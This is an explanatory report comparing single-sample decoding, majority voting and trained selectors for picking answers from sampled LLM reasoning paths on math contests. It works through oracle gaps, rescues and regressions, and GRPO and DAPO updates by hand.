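# Trained selection among sampled reasoning paths compared with majority voting and single-sample decoding

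## What are the three ways of getting one answer from a model that can be sampled many times?

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time, usually with some randomness, so running it eight times on the same mathematics problem tends to produce eight different solutions, which may not reach the same answer. There are three ways to get one answer. The one that takes the least computation is to run the model once and keep the result. Another, widely used since 2022, is to run it several times and return the most frequent answer. More recently, researchers have trained models to read the solutions and pick a correct one.

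Researchers have compared these rules mainly on competition mathematics, using mostly open models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. These models are small by the standards of late 2026, so the results may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

### How a model writes, and why two runs differ

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a vocabulary of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand. At each step the model computes a score for every token, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Choosing a token is a separate step. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) compares it to throwing a dart at a line of length one, cut into pieces as long as the tokens' probabilities. A token with probability 0.45 covers 45% of the line, so a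 throw has a 45% chance of hitting it. The chosen token is added to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next one, repeating until the text ends.

Temperature is a setting that changes the probabilities of the possible next tokens before the model samples one. Dividing every token's score by the temperature T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. For example, if only two tokens are possible and their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 at T = 1, they become about 0.69 and 0.31 at T = 0.5, and about 0.55 and 0.45 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches one.

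A single different token can change the rest of the text, because the model computes all later probabilities from what it has already written. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post, the AI company Thinking Machines asked an open model for a text about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 runs went on to give his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The runs produced 80 different texts in total.

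Sampled solutions to a mathematics problem might diverge because one sets up an equation while another lists cases, or because one contains an arithmetic slip. Each complete worked solution, ending in a final answer, is a reasoning path. Two randomly sampled paths of any length are very unlikely to be identical. If the most likely token had probability 0.45 at each of ten steps, a run would select it at all ten steps only about once in 2,900 attempts.

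### A single answer: greedy decoding and pass@1

Suppose a model, called the generator, answers one contest question eight times. Each of the eight reasoning paths is a candidate. Four candidates end in 40, three end in 42 and one ends in 17. The correct answer is 42.

Someone who takes one of the eight at random gets the right answer with probability 3/8, or 37.5%. This is called single-sample accuracy, or pass@1. It is an average over draws and, on a test set, over questions too. Researchers often draw many samples to estimate it. *The Majority is not always right* (Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses 64 per problem.

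Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step instead of sampling, so in principle it always gives the same answer. In practice the answer can vary, as it did in the 1,000 Feynman texts above, which all came from greedy decoding. Thinking Machines traced the differences to rounding, which varies with how many requests a server handles at once, and removed them by changing the arithmetic. We can't tell from the eight samples what greedy decoding would return for our question. It might return 40, the most common answer, but taking the most probable token at each step does not always lead to the most probable answer.

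Greedy accuracy and pass@1 can differ widely. Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Entropy Regularization*, measured both for the same small models after ordinary fine-tuning. On grade-school word problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 49.1% with greedy decoding and 38.3% with sampling at temperature 0.8. On harder problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 42.0% with greedy decoding and 37.0% with sampling. The gap depends heavily on the model. Adding a training penalty that concentrates probability on fewer tokens raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's scores to 58.2% and 57.3%.

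Greedy decoding is not always the better choice. Qwen's *Quickstart*, the documentation for a family of open models from Alibaba, advises against greedy decoding when Qwen3 models reason at length, because it can lower quality and cause endless repetition. Several of the main studies of trained selectors used Qwen3 models to generate the candidates.

Most recent papers on selection report pass@1 as the single-sample baseline, while *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022), which made voting popular, measured its gains against greedy decoding, so the gains are not directly comparable. The label "Pass@1" doesn't always identify the baseline, since Dhanakshirur and colleagues use it for both quantities and put the greedy one in their main results. Pass@1 also changes with the temperature, so it describes a model together with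 its settings.

### The most frequent answer: majority vote

Majority vote, also known as self-consistency, returns the most common final answer among the candidates. In the example it returns 40, which is wrong. Despite the name, an answer can win without a majority, as 40 does here with four of the eight votes. Three votes would have been enough if no other answer had received more than two.

Wang and colleagues proposed the method because they hypothesized that correct reasoning paths, even when they differ, reach the same final answer more often than incorrect ones do. That does not hold for the eight samples. The method uses only the last line of each path. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to its path, adjusted for length. On grade-school problems with Google's PaLM model, the weighted count scored 74.1% and the plain count 74.4%,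 so they kept the plain count.

Majority voting needs a program to find the final answer in each path and decide which answers are the same. *RoiRL* (2025) describes a typical procedure in which the model puts its answer in a marked box, symbolic algebra software recognises that 0.5 and 1/2 are equal, and a random draw breaks ties. If 42 had also come up four times in the example, the vote would have returned the right answer half the time.

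### Letting a model pick

A selector is a model that reads the candidates and picks one, or states the answer it judges correct. In the example, a good selector returns 42, although more paths end in 40. It can do this because it reads the working as well as the answers. If the four paths ending in 40 all left out the same case, and the three ending in 42 included it, the selector could detect the omission. But it may miss this and return 40 because that answer is the most common, or return 17 because the argument for it is fluent.

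The designs differ in what the selector writes. *GenSelect* (Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) uses a prompt that numbers the candidates, asks the model to compare them and requires it to end with the number of the best one. An aggregator reads the candidates and writes a new final answer. Zhao and colleagues tell their aggregator that any, all or none of the candidates may be correct, and that it should repair and combine them. An aggregator could therefore return 41 in the example, which no candidate contains. A verifier scores one candidate at a time for correctness, and the user keeps the one with the highest score.

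A selector can rely on prompting alone, as in *GenSelect*, without being trained to select. The trained selectors this report focuses on learn from sets of candidates with known correct answers, typically through a reward for each correct choice.

The eight samples form a hard set, meaning that their most frequent answer is wrong. A selector that correctly returns 42 where the vote returned 40 has made a rescue. If 42 had appeared four times and 40 three times, the vote would be right, and a selector that returned 40 would have made a regression. A selector is more accurate than the vote only if it makes more rescues than regressions.

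### The ceiling: oracle accuracy

Oracle accuracy, or pass@k, is the share of questions for which at least one of k candidates is correct. In the example, pass@8 counts the question as solved because the correct answer, 42, is among the eight candidates. A method that only picks one of the candidates can't score higher than oracle accuracy, even if it always picks a correct one when there is one. An aggregator could in principle exceed it by writing a correct answer that isn't among the candidates.

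Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k samples is correct, so it tends to rise with k. If each independent sample is correct with probability 3/8, the chance that at least one of eight is correct is 1 − (5/8)⁸, or about 98%. The oracle gap is oracle accuracy (pass@k) minus majority-vote accuracy, which is the most a better selector could gain over voting. Zhao and colleagues report that on a 2025 contest, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had a pass@1 of 35.7%, a majority-vote accuracy of 45.9% over eight samples, and a pass@8 of 61.4%, giving an oracle gap of 15.5 points.

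### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | One run | One fixed answer, which the samples do not reveal |
| Single random sample | One run | 42 with probability 3/8 |
| Majority vote | Several runs, and short answers that a program can match | 40 |
| Selector | Several runs, and a model that can read all the candidates | 42, if it judges well |
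| Oracle (pass@8) | Several runs, and the correct answer | Counts as solved |

The oracle needs the answer key, so it can only be used for measurement. Voting requires that correct answers match, which is easy to overlook because contest answers are mostly numbers. Two correct programs for the same task will rarely match character for character, and two good essays never will, so each candidate gets one vote and counting cannot pick a winner. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (Xia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) notes that this limits voting on open-ended tasks. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues, 2026), which trains small selectors for both mathematics and code, accordingly gives no majority score for its programming test.

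A selector needs only text to read, so it can work on programs and, in principle, on essays, though it is harder to train where nobody can check the answers. It is limited by the length of its input. In *GenSelect*, one of the selectors could handle only 40,960 tokens, including its own reasoning, so Toshniwal and colleagues ran a knockout tournament when there were more than 16 candidates. They also showed the selector summaries of the candidates, because the full reasoning had brought no significant benefit in early trials. Summaries also suit models with shorter context limits.

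### The test sets

Six test sets recur in the literature on selection.

- GSM8K is a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, about 1,000 of them for testing, which take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced it.
- MATH is a larger and harder set of competition problems in seven subjects, with answers that may be fractions, intervals or formulas.
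- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school contest with whole-number answers. Papers use the 30 problems of a given year.
- HMMT is the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, a contest for high-school students that covers a broader range of topics.
- LiveCodeBench is a collection of dated programming problems. Unit tests, which run a program on fixed inputs, decide whether it is correct.
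- MMLU-Pro is a set of multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects, from law to physics.

The contest sets are small. In a set of 30 problems, each is worth 3.3 points, so a lead of two or three points may rest on a single question. Zhao and colleagues draw 128 samples per problem, split them into 16 sets of eight and average the results. This removes much of the sampling noise, but the number of questions is still small. *GenSelect* instead pools several contests into 256 problems. The two papers also use different HMMT sets. Zhao and colleagues use 30 problems from each year, while *GenSelect* uses 62 to 68 from each tournament.

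### What "outside the training distribution" can mean

A selector's training distribution consists of the questions it is trained on, the generator that produces the candidates, and the size and mix of the candidate sets. When a paper reports that a selector "generalises", at least one of these differs between training and testing, and the meaning of the claim depends on which.

The test questions may differ from the training questions while the subject stays the same. In *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2025) train on GSM8K and MATH, then test on AIME and other harder contests. New questions of the same difficulty are a much weaker test, which every serious evaluation includes anyway.

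The subject may change, as when Qi and colleagues try the same selectors on MMLU-Pro, or when a selector trained on mathematics chooses between programs. The form of the answer and the typical mistakes usually change too.

The generator may differ between training and testing. Zhao and colleagues train on candidates from a 1.7-billion-parameter model and test on candidates from an 8-billion-parameter one. A stronger generator makes fewer errors, but they may be harder to spot.

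The number of candidates at test time may also differ from the number used in training. Zhao and colleagues train with eight and treat any other number as out of distribution, while Qi and colleagues train with five and test with up to twenty.

The mix of right and wrong candidates also changes between training and testing, though papers seldom list this as a test of generalisation. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal and colleagues train only on sets with at least one correct candidate and no more than half correct. The eight samples in our example would qualify, but ordinary test questions also produce many sets with no correct candidate and many with seven of eight correct, which would not.

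## When does the majority vote fail, and how often could a selector put it right?

The majority vote fails when the model's most likely answer is wrong. Drawing more samples does not help, because it makes that answer more likely to win. A selector can correct the vote only when at least one of the sampled answers is right, and on recent contest problems this is true of fewer than half of the questions the vote gets wrong.

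### What the vote converges to

For a given question, model and temperature, each reasoning path has a fixed probability of ending in each possible answer. Because the paths are independent draws, the share ending in each answer approaches that answer's probability as the number of paths grows. The vote therefore settles on the most probable answer, even when that answer is wrong.

How quickly the vote settles depends on the margin, which is the probability of the most probable answer minus the probability of the runner-up. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, prove a bound for K samples, a margin of γ and r rival answers:

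probability that the vote misses the most probable answer ≤ r · exp(−Kγ²/2)

The proof compares the most probable answer with one rival at a time. A path scores +1 if it ends in the most probable answer, −1 if it ends in the rival and 0 otherwise. Each path's expected score is at least γ, and the rival can tie or win only if the K scores add up to zero or less. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how likely a sum of bounded independent terms is to stray far from its expected value, the probability of this is at most exp(−Kγ²/2). Adding these probabilities for all r rivals gives the bound.

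The bound depends on the square of the margin, so halving the margin quadruples the number of samples needed for the same guarantee. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.3 and seven wrong answers have 0.1 each, so that the margin is 0.2. The bound then guarantees a 95% success rate with 248 or more samples. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives a tighter bound that replaces γ²/2 with (√p₁ − √p₂)², where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the correct answer and a wrong one. It gives the same guarantee with 93 samples. These are worst-case figures, and real votes usually need fewer samples.

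Nguyen and colleagues also prove the converse. If the correct answer has probability p₁ and some wrong answer has a higher probability p₂, the chance that the vote returns the correct answer is at most exp(−K(√p₂ − √p₁)²), which shrinks towards zero as K grows. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, prove similar bounds in both directions and call voting a "mode amplifier", where the mode is the most probable answer.

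### Two questions with eight samples each

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability 0.4, and its wrong answers never coincide. With eight samples, the correct answer wins outright if it comes up at least twice, which happens 89.4% of the time. If it comes up once (9.0%), eight different answers tie and a random draw picks the correct one an eighth of the time. The vote is therefore right about 90% of the time, although any single path is more likely to be wrong than right. At least one of the eight paths is correct 98% of the time (pass@8 = 1 − 0.6⁸). The gap of about 8 points consists entirely of eight-way ties, in which a selector would have to find the one correct path among eight that all disagree.

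On another question the correct answer has probability 0.3, one particular wrong answer has 0.5, perhaps because of a tempting shortcut, and the remaining 0.2 is spread over answers that never repeat. With eight samples the vote is right only about 26% of the time, which is worse than the 30% for a single random sample. The bound of Nguyen and colleagues limits the vote's accuracy to at most 8% with 100 samples and 0.6% with 200. Pass@8 is still 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%, so in about 68 of every 100 sets of eight the vote is wrong but a selector could pick the correct answer.

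The two questions have similar single-sample accuracy, 40% and 30%, but differ in whether their wrong answers agree. If the wrong answers to the 40% question were all the same, the vote over eight samples would be right 29% of the time instead of 90%. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) gives a similar example with a fixed pool of 20 stored answers, eight of them correct. A vote over nine answers drawn from the pool is right 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong answers are identical and 97.8% if they all differ. A log that records only which samples were correct is therefore not enough to work out how well voting would have done.

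### Errors on real questions

Early results suggested that wrong answers mostly differ from one another. Wang and colleagues drew 40 samples per question and compared the majority vote with greedy decoding. On GSM8K, voting raised the accuracy of the 540-billion-parameter PaLM from 56.5% to 74.4%, and that of a version of GPT-3 from 60.1% to 78.0%. On multiple-choice algebra problems, PaLM gained 12.5 percentage points.

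Weaker models gained much less. The 20-billion-parameter UL2 went from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K, and it scored 0.0% with either method on a puzzle about joining the last letters of four words. The theory predicts this, because when a model almost never reaches the correct answer, that answer is seldom the most probable one.

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) found similar gains with Minerva, a family of PaLM models that Google trained further on scientific and mathematical text. On the MATH test set, the 62-billion-parameter version scored 27.6% with greedy decoding and 43.4% with a majority vote over 256 samples.

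They also found that majority voting stops improving early, while pass@k keeps improving. On MATH, 64 samples were enough for 97% of the accuracy that voting reached with many more, and on GSM8K 16 were enough. Their explanation is that extra samples only sharpen the estimate of which answer is most common, while pass@k gains from rare answers and can keep rising. With 256 samples, pass@k for the 62-billion-parameter model was 84.5%, about 41 points above majority voting.

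Part of that gap comes from luck, because a path can contain bad reasoning and still end in the right number, and this is more likely to happen when more paths are sampled. Lewkowycz and colleagues read solutions to questions that the vote got wrong and only one sampled path got right, and judged that about 30% of these solutions had reached the correct answer by faulty reasoning. Excluding these solutions, they put pass@256 at somewhere above 68%. Even a selector that judged every argument perfectly would have no good basis for choosing a lucky path, so oracle accuracy at large k overstates what a selector could achieve.

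*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) tested majority voting on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, using stored samples from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small open model. The vote's accuracy leveled off at 45% by about 64 samples. By 256 samples, at least one correct answer had appeared for 88% of the problems.

In the same data, Llama gave the correct answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so more than half of the vote's successes came on problems that the model usually got wrong. The vote could succeed there because the wrong answers were scattered. Wang and colleagues' hypothesis that correct paths agree more than incorrect ones held on those problems, but it failed on the 43% of problems where a correct answer was sampled and lost the vote.

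### Hard questions, and why the tally gives no warning

On difficult questions, majority voting can lower the chance of a correct answer more often than it raises it. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) sampled two small models 64 times each on every question of GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Compared with a single random sample, majority voting over the 64 samples lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B.

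Average accuracy still went up slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. Voting pushes a 30% chance of being right on a question close to 0% or 100%, and a few large gains (up to 70 points on one question) outweighed many smaller losses. Llama's starting point is barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so we probably can't infer much about stronger models from its result. With only four options, wrong answers are also more likely to match than they are on contest problems.

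For Qwen and Llama, the size of the majority's lead did not separate correct votes from incorrect ones. Bahuguna found that even on the questions where the samples agreed most, Qwen's vote was right only 52.5% of the time and Llama's only 28.6%. A rule that accepted the vote of eight samples when at least three quarters of them agreed, and otherwise drew 64, scored 36.8% for Qwen, against 36.9% for always drawing 64. If this is generally true of hard questions, vote counts alone give a selector little information, and any improvement over voting must come from reading the solutions.

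### The ceiling for a perfect selector

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, give the most direct estimate of how many wrong votes a selector could correct on current problems. They tested three open reasoning models on 30 questions from each of five contests held in 2025 and 2026, including AIME and two HMMT rounds. The models were OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking (Qwen3-30B for short) and the smaller DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B (R1-8B for short). For each model and question, Ma and Zhang divided 64 stored reasoning paths into four sets of 16. Three sets served as repeated votes, and the fourth supplied material for the methods meant to improve on those votes.

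Averaged over the three models, the majority vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one of the 16 paths reached the correct answer in 87.7%. A selector that always picked a correct path when there was one would therefore score 9.3 points higher than the vote.

The vote was wrong in 21.6% of cases, and in 43% of those the correct answer was among the candidates, which again gives a ceiling of 9.3 points for a selector. The 95% confidence interval for the 43% runs from 32% to 56%, so the ceiling could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 12 points. In the other wrong votes, 12.3% of all cases, no path reached the correct answer, so only a method that produces new answers, such as an aggregator, could succeed.

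Other studies give larger and smaller gaps. Li and Long drew nine samples per problem on MATH-500, and a wrong answer got more votes than the correct one on 28.4% of problems for OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini and 27.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. For each model, the correct answer appeared among the samples but was outvoted on 6.6% of all problems. A selector could also gain a little by breaking ties correctly. The table's figures for Li and Long are calculated from these shares, counting a tie as half a success.

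| Study | Model | Questions | Samples | Majority vote | Oracle accuracy | Oracle gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Long | gpt-4.1-mini | MATH-500 | 9 | 71% | 78% | 7 |
| Li and Long | Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 9 | 72% | 79% | 8 |
| Ma and Zhang | Three open models | 150 contest questions | 16 | 78.4% | 87.7% | 9.3 |
| Lewkowycz and colleagues | Minerva 62B | MATH | 256 | 43.4% | 84.5% | 41 |
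| Bay and Yearick | Llama-3.2-1B | MATH-500 | 256 | 45% | 88% | 43 |
| Bay and Yearick | Llama-3-8B | GSM8K | 10,000 | 87% | 100% | 13 |

The gaps above 40 points come from weak models sampled 256 times. A selector that is given only eight or sixteen candidates would not have most of those paths to choose from, so the rows with nine and sixteen samples better indicate how much it could gain. Even with few samples, the gap can be larger when a weaker model answers harder questions, as in the 15.5-point gap that Zhao and colleagues measured.

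### Counting rescues and regressions

A real selector will make regressions as well as rescues. Ma and Zhang call any change from the vote's answer to a different one an override, which includes replacing one wrong answer with another. A change of that kind leaves accuracy where it was. The accounting is then simple:

change in accuracy = (rescues − regressions) / cases

Suppose a selector handles 200 questions and overrides the vote on 30 of them. It makes 14 rescues and 6 regressions, and swaps one wrong answer for another on the other 10. Accuracy rises by (14 − 6)/200, or 4 percentage points. A more cautious selector with 9 rescues and 1 regression would gain the same 4 points with far fewer changes. Reporting only the gain hides this difference, which matters to users who would be upset to see correct answers overturned.

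The accounting also shows why a good vote is hard to beat. In Ma and Zhang's data, a selector could repair 9.3 wrong votes per 100 cases but could also overturn 78.4 correct ones. If it repaired half of the repairable votes, it would lose the whole gain by overturning 6% of the correct ones. The risk is somewhat smaller in practice, because a selector that only chooses among the sampled answers cannot overturn a correct vote when all 16 paths agree.

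### More reasoning, programs and a second model

Ma and Zhang compared three ways of overriding the majority vote. Each used eight additional attempts at the question and replaced the voted answer only if at least k of them agreed on the same different answer. They tried every k from 5 to 8. None of the three is a trained selector, and all can introduce answers that the original 16 paths did not contain.

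**More reasoning by the same model** changed almost nothing. When at least five of the eight new paths had to agree (k = 5), it overrode the vote in 1% of cases and raised accuracy by 0.7 points. With k = 7 or 8, it never overrode the vote. When the original vote was wrong, no answer got five of the new votes 60% of the time, and the new paths confirmed the wrong answer 31% of the time. One would expect this, since the new paths came from the same distribution that had produced the wrong vote.

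**Executed programs** did better. The model wrote eight Python programs to compute the answer, and Ma and Zhang ran them. Per 100 cases, k = 5 produced 2.81 rescues and 0.67 regressions, while k = 6 produced 2.59 rescues and no regressions. The stricter rule therefore gained slightly more, 2.6 points against 2.15. Requiring all eight programs to agree cut the gain to 1.7 points, with overrides on only eight distinct questions. Often the main limit was that too few programs ran and printed a usable answer.

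Running the code may not be what helped, since writing a program is also a different way of thinking about a problem. Ma and Zhang tested this on a small scale in an earlier round of experiments with gpt-oss-20b. When they ran the programs, accuracy rose by 3.3 points, through overrides on five distinct questions. When the model instead predicted what the same programs would print, it made no overrides.

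The earlier experiments also included two untrained forms of selection. In one, the model that had written the candidates judged its own five most frequent answers, and could override the original answer only by rejecting it and accepting one alternative unanimously. This gained 0.1 points. In the other, the larger gpt-oss-120b saw the problem and a list of R1-8B's five leading answers and picked one. Accuracy rose by 4.9 points on the test questions but fell by 1.1 on the development questions, so the results are too inconsistent to support a strong conclusion.

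**A second model** produced the largest changes. When it was more accurate than the first model, it made 9.04 rescues per 100 cases with k = 5, and rescues outnumbered regressions at every k. Under unanimity, rescues fell to 0.52 per 100 cases. When the second model was less accurate, the change in accuracy ranged from −1.2 to +0.5 points, and the confidence interval included zero at every setting.

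These gains look less impressive beside the stronger model's own score. R1-8B alone scored 69.6% with a vote over 16 paths. Letting Qwen3-30B override it with k = 5 raised the score by 14 points to 83.6%, but Qwen3-30B alone scored 84.2%. The best combination, in which Qwen3-30B overrode gpt-oss-20b, scored 1.8 points higher than Qwen3-30B alone. That is a difference of fewer than three of the 150 questions, and the confidence interval ran from −0.7 to +4.4 points. No pairing at any k clearly beat the stronger of its two models.

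Ma and Zhang also took a majority vote over only the eight paths that the second model had supplied for the overrides, leaving out the first model's 16. With Qwen3-30B as the second model, this vote scored 84.0%. Adding R1-8B's 16 paths to those eight lowered the score at every k.

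## How is a model trained to pick the correct path?

Ma and Zhang's overrides all relied on extra attempts at the question, whereas a trained selector uses only the candidates it is given. During training, the selector makes many choices, a program checks each one against the known answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make correct choices more likely, so nobody has to write examples of good judging.

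### The common recipe

1. Researchers collect thousands of problems with known answers.
2. A generator solves each problem several times.
3. A program labels every candidate right or wrong. For mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and for code it runs unit tests.
4. The researchers group the candidates into sets and put each set into one prompt, together with the problem.
5. The selector reads the prompt, reasons in writing and gives its choice. It does this several times for the same prompt, usually eight or sixteen.
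6. Each attempt earns a reward that depends on whether the choice was correct, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the better attempts more probable.

The labels in step 3 are easy to produce but sometimes wrong. Paths that reach the right number by luck count as correct, as they do in pass@k. Toshniwal and colleagues point out that a faulty program can pass a limited set of tests, and a correct one can fail because of formatting. They give this as one reason their training helped less with code than with mathematics.

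The next three designs all train the selector and leave the generator unchanged. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) criticises this approach because the selector may later receive candidates unlike those it was trained on. Goodman (2026), in *SPIRAL*, instead trains one model to both write and combine the candidates.

### Three designs

In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal and colleagues use reinforcement learning with the *GenSelect* prompt to train Qwen3-1.7B to return the number of the candidate it selects. This method is called "RL-trained GenSelect" here. Qwen3-1.7B also generates the candidates. From a large collection of mathematics problems, the researchers kept 37,000 that Qwen3-1.7B solved less than half the time. For each problem they built up to four prompts of 2 to 16 candidates, with at least one candidate correct and at most half. They discarded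 prompts longer than 16,000 tokens. They trained a separate selector for code in much the same way.

When a selector outputs the index of a sampled path, researchers can label every possible choice before training starts and look up the label to give a reward. A selector that writes a new solution needs a check after every attempt, which is quick when the answer is a number but can be slow when it is a program.

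Zhao and colleagues accept that drawback and train their aggregator, AggLM, to write a new solution. It also starts as Qwen3-1.7B and learns from that model's candidates. They sampled 128 solutions to each of about 40,000 problems and divided them into 16 sets of eight. They kept all the hard sets and added some easy ones, meaning sets whose most frequent answer is right. This gave them 446,220 training examples. To fit eight candidates into 16,384 tokens, they included only the solution written at the end of each path in the prompt, not the long reasoning before it.

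AggLM receives a reward for a correct final answer whether or not any candidate contained it. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, all eight candidates were wrong, but the aggregator worked out the correct answer, 510, after nearly choosing a candidate's answer of 508.

Qi and colleagues train a Sample Set Aggregator (SSA) that states a final answer. They prompt it to identify one correct answer among the candidates, but it can give an answer that none of them contains. They start from small Qwen2.5 base models (0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters), which have not been trained to follow instructions. Each training prompt contains a GSM8K or MATH problem and five candidates from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in random order. Qi and colleagues removed sets with more than 4,000 tokens or fewer than three valid answers, leaving 17,400 sets, and did not filter by difficulty. Average accuracy fell when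 they trained with eight candidates instead of five. They suspect that longer lists repeat the same answers more often and push the model towards counting votes.

| | RL-trained GenSelect | AggLM | SSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Number of a candidate | New solution | Final answer |
| Candidates per set | 2 to 16 | 8 | 5 |
| Correct candidates per set | At least one, at most half | Any number | Any number |
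| Reward | For a correct choice | 1 if correct, 0 if not | 1 if correct, 0.05 if only the format is right, 0 otherwise |
| Attempts per prompt | 16 for mathematics, 8 for code | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithm | DAPO | GRPO | GRPO |

### One GRPO update, worked by hand

AggLM and SSA use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same prompt, because a correct choice means more on a difficult set of paths than on an easy one. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to estimate the expected reward. GRPO doesn't need this second model, which saves a good deal of memory.

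Each attempt gets a score called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the selector makes eight attempts at the set from the running example, where the correct answer is 42, and three attempts choose 42. The rewards are three 1s and five 0s, with a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of √(0.375 × 0.625), or about 0.484. A correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = +1.29, and a wrong one has (0 − 0.375)/0.484 = −0.77.

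The update then raises the probability of every token in the three correct attempts, with a weight of 1.29, and lowers it for every token in the five wrong ones, with a weight of 0.77. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a muddled detour in a correct attempt gets as much credit as the step that settled the question. Training distinguishes useful reasoning from detours only over many prompts, because useful reasoning appears more often in attempts that succeed.

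The advantages depend on how many attempts succeed. If one of the eight is correct, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. If seven are correct, they get +0.38 each and the single failure gets −2.65. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the selector learns nothing from that prompt.

Dividing by the standard deviation is debatable. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that it gives more weight to questions on which nearly all attempts had the same result. The division raises the advantage of the one correct attempt in eight from 0.875 to 2.65, and that of a correct attempt in an evenly split group from 0.5 to 1. The textbook also gives an argument for keeping the division, that a rare success on a hard question may be just what the model should learn from.

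The division also amplifies SSA's small format reward. Suppose all eight attempts are wrong, but seven follow the required format and one does not. The rewards are seven 0.05s and one 0, and the advantages are +0.38 and −2.65, the same as if the seven had been correct and the other wrong. So when the selector cannot find the answer, training still pushes it toward the required format as strongly as it would push it toward a correct answer. When some attempts are correct, the format reward has little effect.

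GRPO keeps each update small in two ways. It compares a token's new probability with its old one and stops rewarding increases or decreases beyond a set limit, often 20%. It also subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the starting model. The penalty's weight was 0.04 in DeepSeek's original experiments, 0.01 for SSA and 0.001 for AggLM, so it restricted AggLM the least.

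### What DAPO changes

RL-trained GenSelect uses DAPO, a modified GRPO that researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University describe in *DAPO* (2025). It makes five changes:

- It drops every group in which all attempts succeed or all fail, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of groups that can teach something.
- It lets probabilities rise by up to 28% in an update instead of 20%, while decreases stay capped at 20%. Under the old limit a token with probability 0.01 could reach only 0.012, so unusual lines of reasoning had little chance to grow, and the attempts became nearly identical.
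- It gives every token equal weight. GRPO gives every attempt equal weight, so a token in a long attempt counts for less than one in a short attempt.
- It phases in a penalty as an attempt approaches the length limit. A sound attempt that runs slightly long then no longer gets the same treatment as a wrong one.
- It removes the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

The researchers tested the changes while training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to solve problems. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 30% with plain GRPO to 50% with all the changes. The largest gain, from 42% to 50%, came from dropping the uninformative groups, which was the last change added. The order in which the changes were added may have affected how much each one helped, and the gains may not carry over to training a selector.

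### Why the mix of training sets matters

Without filtering, most sets of sampled paths used to train a selector are easy, meaning that the majority answer is correct. AggLM's data had 270 easy sets for every 100 hard ones, so a model could earn the reward on about 73% of sets by returning the most frequent answer.

Zhao and colleagues tested several mixtures, each with all the hard sets and a different number of easy sets, given as a percentage of the number of hard sets. The table shows the accuracy of the resulting aggregators on four contests.

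| Easy sets per 100 hard sets | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.2% | 46.1% | 27.8% | 28.7% |
| 5 | 68.9% | 48.7% | 33.3% | 31.9% |
| 50 | 70.7% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| 270 (all of them) | 66.2% | 46.7% | 30.0% | 28.9% |
| No training | 63.6% | 44.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |

Training only on hard sets was barely better than no training, and on HMMT 2024 it was worse. Keeping all the easy sets was little better. Every mixture in between beat both extremes on all four contests, and this consistency is reassuring because the contests are small. The exact proportion hardly matters, since 5 easy sets per 100 hard ones did nearly as well as 50.

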